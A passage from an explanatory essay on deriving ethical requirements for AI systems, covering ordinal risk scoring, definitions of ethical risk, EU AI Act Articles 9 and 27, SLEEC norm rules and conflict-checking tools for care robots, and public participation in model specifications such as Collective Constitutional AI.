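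Many organisations rate each threat from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for severity, multiply the two ratings, and deal with the threats with the highest scores first. Multiplying makes sense when the numbers are real quantities. If a server fails twice a year and each failure costs €10,000, the expected loss is €20,000 a year, and a €5,000 backup that prevents it is worth buying.

Ratings from 1 to 5 are not quantities of this kind. They put threats in order, but a severity of 4 need not be twice as bad as a severity of 2. The team could equally well label the five levels of severity 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which would keep them in the same order. For two threats to the triage model, the choice of labels decides which comes first:

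| Threat | Likelihood | Severity | Product | Product with the other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor notes hide an emergency | 2 | 5 | 10 | 2 × 16 = 32 |
| The model is offline and patients wait longer | 4 | 3 | 12 | 4 × 4 = 16 |

Real probabilities would solve this problem, but the team often lacks them. Suppose the hospital treats 500 urgent patients a year who need an interpreter, and staff guess that poor notes hide the emergency in between one case in 1,000 and one in 20. That means between one missed patient every two years and 25 a year. A single rating of "2" wouldn't show this uncertainty, although reducing it may be the most useful thing the team could do. Two nurses could narrow the range by reading a few hundred old records in a week.

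Even when the probabilities are accurate, expected harm can mislead if the harm falls on a few people. Suppose 1,500 urgent patients a year speak the staff's language well and 500 do not. One version of the model misses 5 per cent of each group, or 75 and 25 patients. Another misses 3 per cent of the first group and 9 per cent of the second, or 45 patients in each. The second version has the lower expected harm because it misses 90 patients instead of 100. But it misses almost twice as many of the people the requirement is meant to protect, and it exceeds the hospital's limit on the difference between the groups.

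Someone who cares only about the total may still prefer the second version, and missing ten fewer patients is a serious argument for it. The hospital could try to keep the improvement for the larger group while it works on the smaller one. But it should recognize that it has a choice to make before relying on a multiplication to decide.

Judging threats only as "realistic" or not avoids false precision, but it still hides a judgement. A manager who has never needed an interpreter may think it unrealistic that a nurse would go without one. The team can reduce this problem by keeping a threat on the list if any group that would suffer from it considers it realistic. It can then record separately how bad the outcome would be, who would bear it, whether it is reversible, and what evidence there is of how often it occurs. Executives will find four columns harder to sort than one number, but they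 will be able to see what they are deciding when they set priorities.

### Harms, wrongs and failed responsibilities

Value-based engineering starts from a requirement and looks for threats to it, while other methods start from something else that could fail. Their definitions of ethical risk also partly differ, and Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) compare several. IEEE 7000 defines it as a risk to ethical values, where risk means the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". BS 8611, a British standard for robots, defines it in terms of the probability of ethical harm, which includes harm to psychological, social and environmental well-being. The European Union's AI Act does not define ethical risk, but it defines risk in general as a combination of the probability and severity of harm.

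Douglas and colleagues object that definitions based on harm overlook wrongs. A reckless driver who happens to hit nobody has wronged other people without harming them. Likewise, a patient may get treatment in time and still have a complaint if the hospital never told her that it used software to help decide how long she would wait.

They therefore define an ethical risk as the possibility that a stakeholder fails in an ethical responsibility towards another stakeholder. To find such risks, an analyst asks who makes the decisions, who benefits, and who bears the risk. Sometimes one person does all three, but in one of their examples the roles are split. A developer sells an AI system that designs surgical tools for individual patients. The developer makes the decisions and profits, while the technician who 3D-prints a tool bears the risk of a flawed design. People who benefit from a risk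 without bearing it may be too willing to take it.

Douglas and colleagues' other main example is a company that runs driverless taxis in a suburb. Passengers choose to depend on the company's decisions, but pedestrians and other drivers have no such choice, and they cannot stop the company from using their roads short of campaigning for a ban. The paper draws on a political theory that calls such unchecked power "domination". On their account, effective rules and the company's own responsibilities can keep dependence from turning into domination. The company has to reduce the risks, explain accidents, and accept blame for those it could have foreseen and prevented.

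Emergency patients are more like the pedestrians than the passengers, because someone with chest pain cannot search for a hospital that doesn't use a triage model. A team that asks only about thresholds could miss this. One possible response is to give patients' representatives a vote on the residual risk, so that the people who sign the entry in the register include some who bear that risk.

The definition depends on knowing who owes what to whom, which people often dispute. If the hospital denies that it owes anyone an interpreter, an analyst has to argue for that duty before the lack of an interpreter counts as an ethical risk. The account also identifies duties without specifying how to meet them. It can establish that the developer must reduce the danger of poor notes, but the developer still has to design the control.

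### Looking for risks in interactions and control actions

In *AI Ethics Impact Assessment based on Requirement Engineering*, Nitta, Ohashi and colleagues at Fujitsu describe a procedure to help developers who are not experts in ethics look for risks in each interaction between the parts of a system and its stakeholders. The analyst first draws the system as a diagram with an arrow for each interaction. The analyst then looks up the ethical characteristics for each type of arrow in a table, which the researchers derived from the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI and from past incidents. Finally, the analyst describes how the system could violate each characteristic.

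In one example, a bank uses AI to screen loan applications. The arrow from the model to its result has the characteristic "group fairness", so the analyst considers whether women get worse results. For the arrow from the loan officer to the applicant, the risk is that the officer passes on the model's result without checking whether it is fair. Testing the model alone would not reveal this second risk, because it arises between two people.

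Nitta and colleagues asked eight people with experience of AI ethics cases to judge analyses of nine real incidents. In every case, the participants accepted more than 70 per cent of the links between risks and interactions, though they sometimes added interactions. They also filled in one missing risk per case. Most found this easy when the case involved a familiar kind of discrimination, such as bias in a recruitment tool, but had more trouble with a factory robot that hit a worker. The study shows that experts find the links reasonable, but it cannot show how many risks the procedure misses, because the participants started from incidents that had already happened and from analyses that were nearly complete.

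Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, adapt a method from safety engineering called System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Safety engineers use it to study how a system can get into a dangerous state through the actions that control it, even if no component breaks. The adapted version works backwards from a loss, meaning an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. For the value of transparency, Zhou and Chen trace one chain like this:

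1. Loss: users can no longer get an understandable explanation of a result.
2. Hazard: the explanations are wrong.
3. Unethical AI action: the system gives a wrong explanation.
4. Causal scenarios: the developers chose an unsuitable explanation method, wrong settings or inappropriate data, or did not document the method.
5. Constraint: the system must not give wrong explanations.
6. Requirements: for example, the system displays a measure of how faithfully each explanation reflects the model's workings.

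For each action, the analyst asks what happens if the system performs it and what happens if it doesn't. Both questions are useful for triage, where a missing suggestion may be as dangerous as a wrong one. Safety engineers who use STPA normally also ask what happens if an action comes too early or too late. The published examples leave this question out, although a correct rating is of little use to a patient with a heart attack if it takes twenty minutes to arrive.

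Every requirement comes with a way to verify it, such as a demonstration or a test, and a link back to the loss. But some of the links are weak. The first requirement in this chain is that the system display explanations next to its results, but a system could meet this requirement by displaying wrong explanations. Another constraint is that the system should produce a new explanation if one is wrong, but someone first has to notice the mistake. Many of the losses are losses of documents. Missing records can make harm harder to trace, but a team that starts from missing records may never ask whom the harm would affect.

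Applied to the hospital, each method would draw attention to something different:

| Method | What may fail | What it would bring out in the triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Value-based engineering | An ethical value requirement | Everything that could push the rate of missed cases over the limit |
| Douglas and colleagues | A stakeholder's responsibility towards another | Patients bear a risk that they cannot refuse |
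| Nitta and colleagues | An ethical characteristic of an interaction | Information gets lost between patient, interpreter and nurse |
| Zhou and Chen | The system's ethically acceptable state | A missing suggestion can do as much damage as a wrong one |

No study has compared how many real threats these methods find, but they are easy to combine. A hospital that already has a value register could draw the diagram of interactions to find threats, ask who decides and who bears the risk for each threat, and use the questions from safety engineering for the few actions on which lives depend.

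### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act makes some of this work compulsory for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, is also high-risk if certain conditions apply.

Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to manage known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to be acceptable. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, and then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate. It must also supply information and, where appropriate, training. For the triage model, this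 order favours software that withholds a suggestion over a poster that reminds nurses to call an interpreter.

The Act leaves open how much residual risk is acceptable. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes using established principles to interpret this requirement, including ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). In safety law, this roughly means reducing a risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. A provider therefore can't keep a risk that it could cheaply remove. ALARP helps less when the provider would pay for the reduction and patients would benefit, because someone still has to decide how much the provider should spend to make patients safer.

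Article 27 requires some deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how, how long and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, and what harms those people could face. They must also describe the arrangements for human oversight and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. A recital, which explains the law but is not binding, suggests involving representatives of affected groups.

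Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. Lawmakers justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

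Systems on the market before these dates stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. If a supplier sells the first copy of a triage model in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new rules. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A hospital that buys early may therefore have a model whose supplier is not required to manage risks under Article 9, which is a good reason to ask for a risk analysis in the contract.

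The European Union also made the assessment under Article 27 easier to complete. Deployers can reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment, and the EU's AI Office has to develop a questionnaire for them, including an automated tool. But a hospital could fill in the questionnaire without speaking to any patients. Another change, which already applies, allows providers and deployers to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. Strict conditions apply, for example that anonymised data would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or sooner if the storage period ends. These rules fit the hospital's plan to compare language groups and keep only totals afterwards.

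ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) offers voluntary guidance on assessing how an AI system affects individuals, groups and society. It covers when to assess a system, how to fit the assessment into an organisation's existing procedures, and what to document, including both benefits and harms. An organisation can use it for systems of any legal class. Like IEEE 7000, it lets the organisation decide what is acceptable.

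Werner (2025), in *Researchers Present Value-Based Engineering Solution to EU AI Act Compliance Challenges*, reports on a paper in which Lukas Madl and two colleagues suggest that value-based engineering makes it easier to comply with the Act. Madl runs a consultancy for value-driven design, and Werner's article appeared on the site of a company that cooperates with his consultancy. The claim is plausible for Article 9, since a value register already lists threats, controls and residual risks. But the register alone would not satisfy the Act, which has its own documentation rules.

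### Where legal classes and elicited values diverge

The Act classifies a system mainly by its purpose, whereas elicitation starts from what people in one setting care about. Stakeholders may therefore have no concerns about a high-risk system, or have concerns about one that the Act doesn't classify as high-risk. For example, a bank's customers may be happy with an AI system that approves loans within a minute, but credit scoring is still high-risk under the Act. This classification protects people who don't know that the system turned them down unfairly.

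Conversely, stakeholders may care deeply about something that does not affect a system's legal class. The students in Vienna worried that a smart teddy bear could make children less creative or less brave. Toys come under one of the product laws in Annex I, and an AI component of a toy can be high-risk if it is a safety component. The European Union narrowed this term in 2026 to exclude AI that serves only convenience or user assistance, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. A chat function that gradually replaces a child's friends would probably not count as a safety component if it works as intended.

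Even for a high-risk system, Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through development, design or technical information, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The supplier of the triage model can make its software request an interpreter, but it cannot hire one for the hospital. The hospital might mention the shortage of interpreters in its Article 27 assessment, and the value register assigns the problem to a named manager.

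A team should therefore treat the legal class as a minimum. It takes the full path whenever the law classifies a system as high-risk, even if stakeholders see no danger. It also does so for other systems if a failure could kill someone or damage their health, as Spiekermann and Winkler require.

### Can risk analysis create anything good?

Critics could object that deriving requirements from risk analysis only prevents harm. A triage model that passes every check for threats might be harmless but pointless. Spiekermann and Winkler make a similar complaint about the usual lists of AI principles. They compare transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy to hygiene, because these principles are necessary but do not give a system a good purpose.

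The objection applies only partly to their own method, because the requirement at risk can be a positive one. In the clothes shop, where the core value was help, a staff shortage would harm no one but would prevent the system from doing any good. Risk analysis would list the shortage as a threat and lead to a control, such as a minimum number of assistants per floor. IEEE 7000's definition of risk allows for this, since an objective can be a benefit. Nitta and colleagues explicitly count positive effects among ethical risks.

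The objection is stronger against methods that begin with losses or hazards, as Article 9 and *E-LENS* do, because they have no step at which the analyst asks what the system is for. They also favour the easiest control, which is to remove a feature. A hospital could eliminate every threat from its triage model by switching it off, but patients would be worse off if nurses alone miss more emergencies than the model does. The analysis should therefore compare the residual risk with the risk of not using the system.

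The system's purpose has to come from eliciting and ranking values, not from risk analysis. But a team can avoid losing sight of the purpose as it adds controls by writing a requirement for it. The hospital might require that urgent patients in both language groups see a doctor at least five minutes sooner than before, and then ask what could prevent this. If the doctors are already working at full capacity, rating patients faster will only move them from one queue to another, and the hospital would do better to spend the money on another doctor.

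## Writing norms as rules that software can check for conflicts

Every control adds a rule, and rules that different people write for different reasons can contradict each other. Suppose the hospital also promises that its triage model will rate every patient within ten minutes. If nobody can find an interpreter, the software cannot both meet this deadline and withhold its suggestion until an interpreter has taken part. A careful reader may notice this conflict, but such conflicts are much harder to find among thirty rules with exceptions and time limits.

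Software can check norms for conflicts if people write the norms in a fixed form. One such form is the SLEEC rule, which states a social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norm for a robot or other autonomous system.

### From a principle to a rule with exceptions

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) explains how a group of stakeholders can write these rules. Its example is a robot that helps someone get dressed at home. The robot has cameras, understands speech, receives data from the user's smart watch, and can open and close the curtains.

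The group starts with broad principles. Townsend and colleagues use the philosopher W. D. Ross's seven duties, which include justice, gratitude and not harming others, and add principles from law, professional codes and cultural sources, without ranking any of them. For each principle, the group looks for a "proxy", something definite enough for a robot to act on, and matches it to the robot's capabilities. For example, following the user's instructions is a proxy for autonomy, and the robot can do this if it has speech recognition. A rule about distress is useless if the robot cannot detect it, though the group may decide that the robot needs a new sensor.

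This gives a first rule: when the user asks the robot to open the curtains, it opens them. Lawyers, ethicists, carers and users then look for harm the rule could do and add exceptions:

1. If the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why.
2. If the refusal leaves the user highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains after all.

After each exception, the group looks for new problems. It stops when another round would not make it more confident in the rule. Townsend and colleagues mention a possible further exception for when the lights are off at night, because opening the curtains would not expose the user then.

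The finished rule is more careful than the first one, but it lets an undressed user have the curtains opened only if she becomes highly distressed. The privacy at stake is her own, and an adult may decide to have her curtains open. The robot could instead point out that she is undressed and ask whether she still wants them open. Someone who needs help with dressing might well suggest this, which is a good reason to include such a person in the group.

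### The form of a rule

A SLEEC rule has the form "when a trigger occurs, then respond, within a time limit, unless an exception holds". The trigger can have a condition, and the exception can specify a different response. Triggers and responses are events, such as a fall or a phone call. Conditions and exceptions depend on "measures", which are facts the system can look up at any moment, such as whether the user is busy.

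Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give a short rule set for a care robot:

| Rule | When | Then | Within | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | It is mealtime | Tell the user | 10 minutes | The user is busy; then remind them later |
| R2 | The smoke alarm goes off | Call emergency support | 2 minutes | |
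| R3 | A person is on the floor | Call emergency support | 4 minutes | The person does not agree; then make no call for 4 minutes |

R2 is written in the language as "when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes". Lawyers and ethicists can read this without training in logic, but they may misread "unless".

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, analyse the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". Most people infer that she misses the meeting if she is in Rome. But the speaker could add, without contradiction, that she may then attend remotely. "Unless" therefore settles only what happens when the exception is false, and the rule needs an "in which case" to settle the rest. Translated into logic on this basis, the curtain rule becomes three statements about a user who asks for open curtains:

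- If she is dressed, the robot opens them.
- If she is undressed and not highly distressed, the robot keeps them closed and explains why.
- If she is undressed and highly distressed, the robot opens them.

In this translation, a later exception applies only if the earlier ones hold too. In the language that Calinescu and colleagues use, the last exception that holds determines the response, whether or not the earlier ones hold. Both readings give the same result for the curtain rule but can differ for others.

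*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for a robot that guides patients with diabetes through exercises. If the patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. The rule has three exceptions, in this order: if the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages her; if it has already encouraged her, it asks what she would like; and if the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

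Suppose a patient completes every repetition but hurts her shoulder. If the last exception that applies takes priority, the robot calls the nurse. On Troquard and colleagues' reading, which De Sanctis and colleagues follow, the robot shows her the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order to avoid unnecessary interruptions, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's other programming. But a physiotherapist who approves the English sentence may not realise which behaviour she has approved, so the team should show her a few such cases along with the rule.

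Conditions such as "highly distressed" raise another difficulty, because distress comes in degrees. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. This avoids a sharp line between calm and distress, but someone still has to decide how much distress should outweigh a given privacy concern.

### Rules that always clash and rules that sometimes do

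*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool that checks for two kinds of conflict.

In a vacuous conflict, one rule can never be followed without breaking another. Suppose one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes if a dressed user asks, and another forbids it to open them within 40 minutes of any request. Every request from a dressed user then forces the robot to break one of the two rules.

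A situational conflict arises only after certain events. Suppose the robot must open the curtains within 40 minutes of calling for support, and must keep them closed for 30 minutes after a dressed user's request. If the request comes 5 minutes after the call, the robot can obey both rules by opening the curtains between minutes 35 and 40. If the request comes 10 minutes after the call and the curtains are still closed, the ban lasts until the deadline, so the robot has to break one of the rules. A person reading the two rules could easily miss this conflict because the rules are compatible most of the time.

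To find a vacuous conflict, the tool translates the rules into a logical formula describing every sequence of events in which the system obeys all of them. It adds the condition that a particular rule's trigger occurs, then runs a solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas. If no sequence meets the condition, the rule has a vacuous conflict. To find a situational conflict, the tool looks for a sequence in which the system has broken no rule so far but can no longer avoid breaking one.

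The same technique reveals three other defects. A rule is redundant if removing it would not permit any new behaviour. A rule set is too restrictive if it rules out something the system is meant to do. For example, if the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call, it cannot stay with her for half an hour, even if everyone wants it to. A rule set is insufficient if the system could obey every rule and still do something people have listed as a concern. The tool then shows a sequence of events in which this happens.

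Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the tool misses some situational conflicts. It looks for moments when one rule requires a response that another rule already blocks, but it can miss conflicts that develop later, when obeying one rule triggers another. A team therefore cannot be certain that its rules never conflict, even if the tool finds no conflicts.

### Consent in a body sensor network

Silva Junior and colleagues derive rules from goals, because a rule alone does not show whose wish it serves or which function depends on it. Their medical network of body-worn sensors monitors a patient's vital signs for emergencies, and the patient can consent to full or partial monitoring.

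The team records consent as a design goal, noting that it serves autonomy, comes from medical ethics and data protection law, and limits monitoring to the vital signs the patient has authorised. The team then divides the goal into tasks, such as explaining the purpose of the monitoring, obtaining consent to full tracking, and switching to partial tracking if the patient changes her mind. For each task, the team notes the trigger, the preconditions, the time limit, the expected result and any event that would prevent it.

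Software turns these notes into SLEEC rules by filling in templates. Two of the resulting rules are, in plain words:

- When outdoor tracking starts, the system must be carrying it out within 300 seconds.
- When the system has switched to partial tracking, it must not carry out outdoor tracking.

The rules clash if the patient changes her consent during outdoor monitoring. Continuing would violate her new choice, but stopping would leave the monitoring goal unmet, so the system has no permitted next step. LEGOS-SLEEC identified this situation and the two rules responsible, which the team could trace to their underlying goals.

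Two experts in requirements engineering and the network's engineer then discussed what to do. The engineer said that switching off the physical sensors would compromise the system. The three agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits them. They also removed the rule against outdoor tracking after a change of consent.

This removed the conflict, but the result is questionable for the patient because the sensors can keep collecting data she no longer wants collected, even though the team had defined the goal as monitoring only what she authorises. How anonymous the data can be is also unclear, since a system that raises an alarm for a patient must identify whose heartbeat it is measuring. No patient took part in the discussion to say whether she would accept the compromise or prefer to take the sensors off.

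### The care robot and the person on the floor

Calinescu and colleagues make rule checking one stage of a five-stage process. Developers list what an AI agent can sense and do, elicit the rules with stakeholders, check the rules for defects, build them into the agent, and verify that the design obeys them. At any stage, they may have to return to an earlier one. If that doesn't help, they abandon the project, which Calinescu and colleagues consider a good outcome because it keeps a harmful agent out of use.

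Their care robot helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta, and calls for help in an emergency. Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer centre in Barcelona helped choose these tasks.

Checking the robot's rules reveals two defects. If the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later, R2 requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes, but R3 forbids any call for another three. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, so that it always ends before R2's deadline.

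R3's other defect is that it forbids the call when the person is unconscious and cannot agree to it, which may be when they need it most. The revised rule forbids the call only if the person is responsive and does not agree. The robot therefore needs a new way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether anyone answers.

The second repair is a clear improvement, but the first handles a fire badly. If the alarm goes off just as the user refuses help, the robot must still wait for up to a minute because of her views about the fall. Banning only calls about the fall would be better, but the checker cannot suggest this because both rules use the same event for any call to emergency support. Calinescu and colleagues let a smoke alarm override the ban in their description of the finished robot, but the revised rule does not include this exception.

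The final stage can reveal faults in a design whose rules are sound. In the example, engineers have modelled a robot that finishes its current task before it responds to an emergency. A verification tool checks the model against R3 and finds a sequence of events in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot calls for support only after five minutes, which is too late.

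### Trials of the tools

Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems, including care robots, a drone that detects tree diseases, and a system that monitors drivers' attention. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules for the systems. All eight co-authored the study but had no part in developing the tool.

The tool needed less than a minute per system. It found no vacuous conflicts, 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundant rules, 2 cases of excessive restriction and 38 concerns that the rules failed to prevent. The participants considered all of these genuine and dismissed another 6 concerns as false alarms. (The study's abstract gives a total of 62 defects, but the results for the nine systems add up to 68.)

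The 20 situational conflicts are the best evidence for the tool, because the participants had already reviewed and discussed the rules by hand without resolving these conflicts. Finding the 38 unprevented concerns depended more on people, who had to think of each concern and write it down before the tool could show that the rules allowed it. Accordingly, 60 per cent of the repairs added a rule.

In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) simplified the defect reports to make them easier to understand, and tested them with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. Each person used both the old and new versions of the tool, on different systems, and two started with the new one. With the new version, the average time to understand and repair a defect fell by 43 per cent for situational conflicts and 52 per cent for unprevented concerns. Every participant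 was faster with it, but each repaired only two defects per version. The new version also autocompleted what participants typed, which accounts for some of the time saved.

In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) gave the task of explanation to a language model. Their tool, SLEEC-LLM, describes each conflict in ordinary English and suggests two repairs. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology had 25 minutes to repair four deliberate defects in a rule set:

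| System | Support | Defects repaired | Time | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care robot | None | 2 of 4 | Ran out | 6 |
| Care robot | Language model | 4 of 4 | 12.5 minutes | 4 |
| Forest drone | None | 2 of 4 | Ran out | 8 |
| Forest drone | Language model | 4 of 4 | 25 minutes | 6 |

The difference is large, but it comes from only two groups. Both groups used the language model first, then worked on the other system without it. Practice should have helped them in the unaided task, though tiredness may have hindered them. The participants also had some trouble with the syntax of the rules.

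More importantly, the study counted a defect as repaired when the checker no longer found it. A group can meet that standard by simply deleting the rule that causes the defect, as the team did with the sensor network. Future trials could ask people who had not seen the original conflict, including some whom the system affects, to judge whether the repaired rules are acceptable.

### Wrong, missing and disobeyed rules

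A consistent rule set can still be wrong. By itself, the rule that ranks housing applicants higher if they resemble the current residents would pass a check for conflicts. The checker would flag it only if someone had added a rule against discrimination or listed discrimination as a concern.

Rule sets are also never complete. Townsend and colleagues accept Alan Turing's point that nobody can write rules for every conceivable circumstance, and they expect groups to keep adding exceptions as they learn more. The checker can also miss conflicts between existing rules because it has no information about what the names of events mean. If one rule requires the robot to "call emergency support" and another forbids it to "contact outsiders", the checker treats these as unrelated actions. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) uses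 language models to supply the missing links between events, which stakeholders often take for granted. A person should confirm each link, since a false one could hide a conflict or make the checker report one that doesn't exist.

Checking the rules for conflicts does not make a system obey them. Calinescu and colleagues propose training the agent on labelled examples of compliant and non-compliant behaviour, and adding guardrails, which are separate software that blocks forbidden actions. Training alone does not guarantee compliance, because a learned model may behave differently in situations unlike its examples. Guardrails are more dependable because they work regardless of what the model has learned. De Sanctis and colleagues built a similar program that monitors a robot and corrects its behaviour while it runs. The program enforced their rules with negligible delay, both in simulation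 and on a real robot.

But a guardrail also depends on what the robot perceives. If a user falls behind the sofa and the camera software fails to recognise a person on the floor, R3 never applies. The robot's records will show that it obeyed every rule, even though the user got no help. A team therefore needs a separate, measurable requirement for each condition that a learned model has to recognise. For the care robot, this could be a limit on the share of falls it misses, tested in real homes with furniture in the way and the lights off.

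## Deriving requirements for general-purpose AI models

The developers of a care robot at least know that they should test it in homes, but a general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chat service, is used in many settings. The same model may help a pupil with homework, summarise a nurse's notes and draft an election leaflet.

Before a team can derive requirements from values, it needs a description of the context and a list of the people affected. The developer of a general-purpose model knows only part of each during training. It can foresee that patients will ask about illnesses, but not whether a nurse will check the answers. Nor can it foresee that a clinic will store the chats, which also affects people who never use the model, such as a sister whose illness a patient mentions. The later steps depend on the same information. Nobody can set a threshold for "understandable"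 without knowing who will read the text, or identify the threat of neighbours seeing the screen without knowing that patients will use the model in a waiting room.

This information may still be missing when people use the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction. The model rarely has information about the user's full situation, what will happen to its answer, or what safeguards exist elsewhere.

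### Waiting until someone adapts the model

Value-based engineering postpones some of the analysis of contexts of use. Spiekermann and Winkler accept that nobody can describe in detail every context in which a computer vision system might be used, from detecting cancer to aiming military drones. They recommend considering contexts as early as possible, and at the latest when someone trains the system for a known industry or applies it there. Their example is Project Maven, in which Google's engineers were unpleasantly surprised to learn that their generic computer vision technology was meant for military use.

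The deadline would have come too late for those engineers, because the surprise came when someone applied the technology to a military project. They could still have refused to continue, but the technology already existed. An earlier list of possible uses, even a rough one, would have let the company decide which customers to turn away, although such a list is far too coarse for setting thresholds.

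The recommendation also assumes that somebody adapts the model. A clinic can now build a chat service by giving a language model a page of instructions, without training it on medical data. The clinic should start its analysis at that point, but a person who asks a general chat app about chest pain uses the model without even this adaptation. Some properties, such as how readily the model expresses uncertainty, also come from the original training and affect everyone who uses the model, including the clinic.

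### A written specification in place of a context

Developers therefore write down how a model should behave wherever people use it. OpenAI has published versions of its Model Spec since 2024. Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026). Colleagues and several Claude models contributed to it, and external reviewers gave feedback.

OpenAI distinguishes hard rules from defaults. Neither customers nor users can override a hard rule, such as the ban on helping to build a bomb. A default applies until someone with enough authority asks for something else. For example, the model should not normally insult people, but it may if a user asks for a comic roast. A default is thus a requirement that applies when nobody has described the context, some of which a customer's instructions supply later.

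Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. This is a sensible way to find contradictions, but it involves only the company's own employees, not the other stakeholders a value workshop would include.

### Four attempts to ask outsiders

Since 2023, researchers have tried to involve other people. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) replaces the list of rules with a "moral graph". *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports on a survey about the Model Spec, and *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) uses further answers from the same participants.

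| | People asked | Their task | What changed | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1,002 US adults | Propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them | A model trained for comparison | Votes ranked the rules; researchers set the cut-off and wording |
| Klingefjord and colleagues | 500 Americans | Describe their values and judge which are wiser | No model; the result was a graph | Votes ranked the values; researchers chose the questions |
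| OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Rank four answers to each prompt | Some wording in the Model Spec | OpenAI's internal review |
| Hitzig and colleagues | The same people, then 297 new ones for a check | Rate and write criteria for good answers | A public dataset | Researchers and a language model selected the main criteria |

### Voting on a constitution

Anthropic trains models with Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model compares possible answers using written principles and the developer trains the final model on these comparisons. Huang and colleagues wanted to see what would happen if the public supplied the principles.

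The researchers recruited a sample that matched the US adult population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, because the survey company's tools did not allow it. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. They supplied 21 statements as examples for the first participants. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, and could then add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, 275 remained.

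Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. It then scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed:

group-aware consensus = (share agreeing in group A) × (share agreeing in group B)

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, so that the training method would work equally well with both. The resulting cut-off score was 0.723. A statement supported by 95 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other scores 0.57 and is excluded, even though most people in both groups agree with it.

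*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the process as more democratic but calls it "a kind of rule by the majority". The scoring is stricter than majority rule, since a statement needs at least 72.3 per cent support in each group. But it protects a minority only if its members vote alike on many statements, so that the software puts them in their own group. People with a rare illness, spread across both groups, lack this protection.

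The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing answers. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful." About half the concepts in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than bad.

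Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness. They gave the standard model a 22-point advantage in harmlessness, which on the usual scale means winning about 53 comparisons in 100. (The results table labels this row "harmfulness", which would reverse the finding.)

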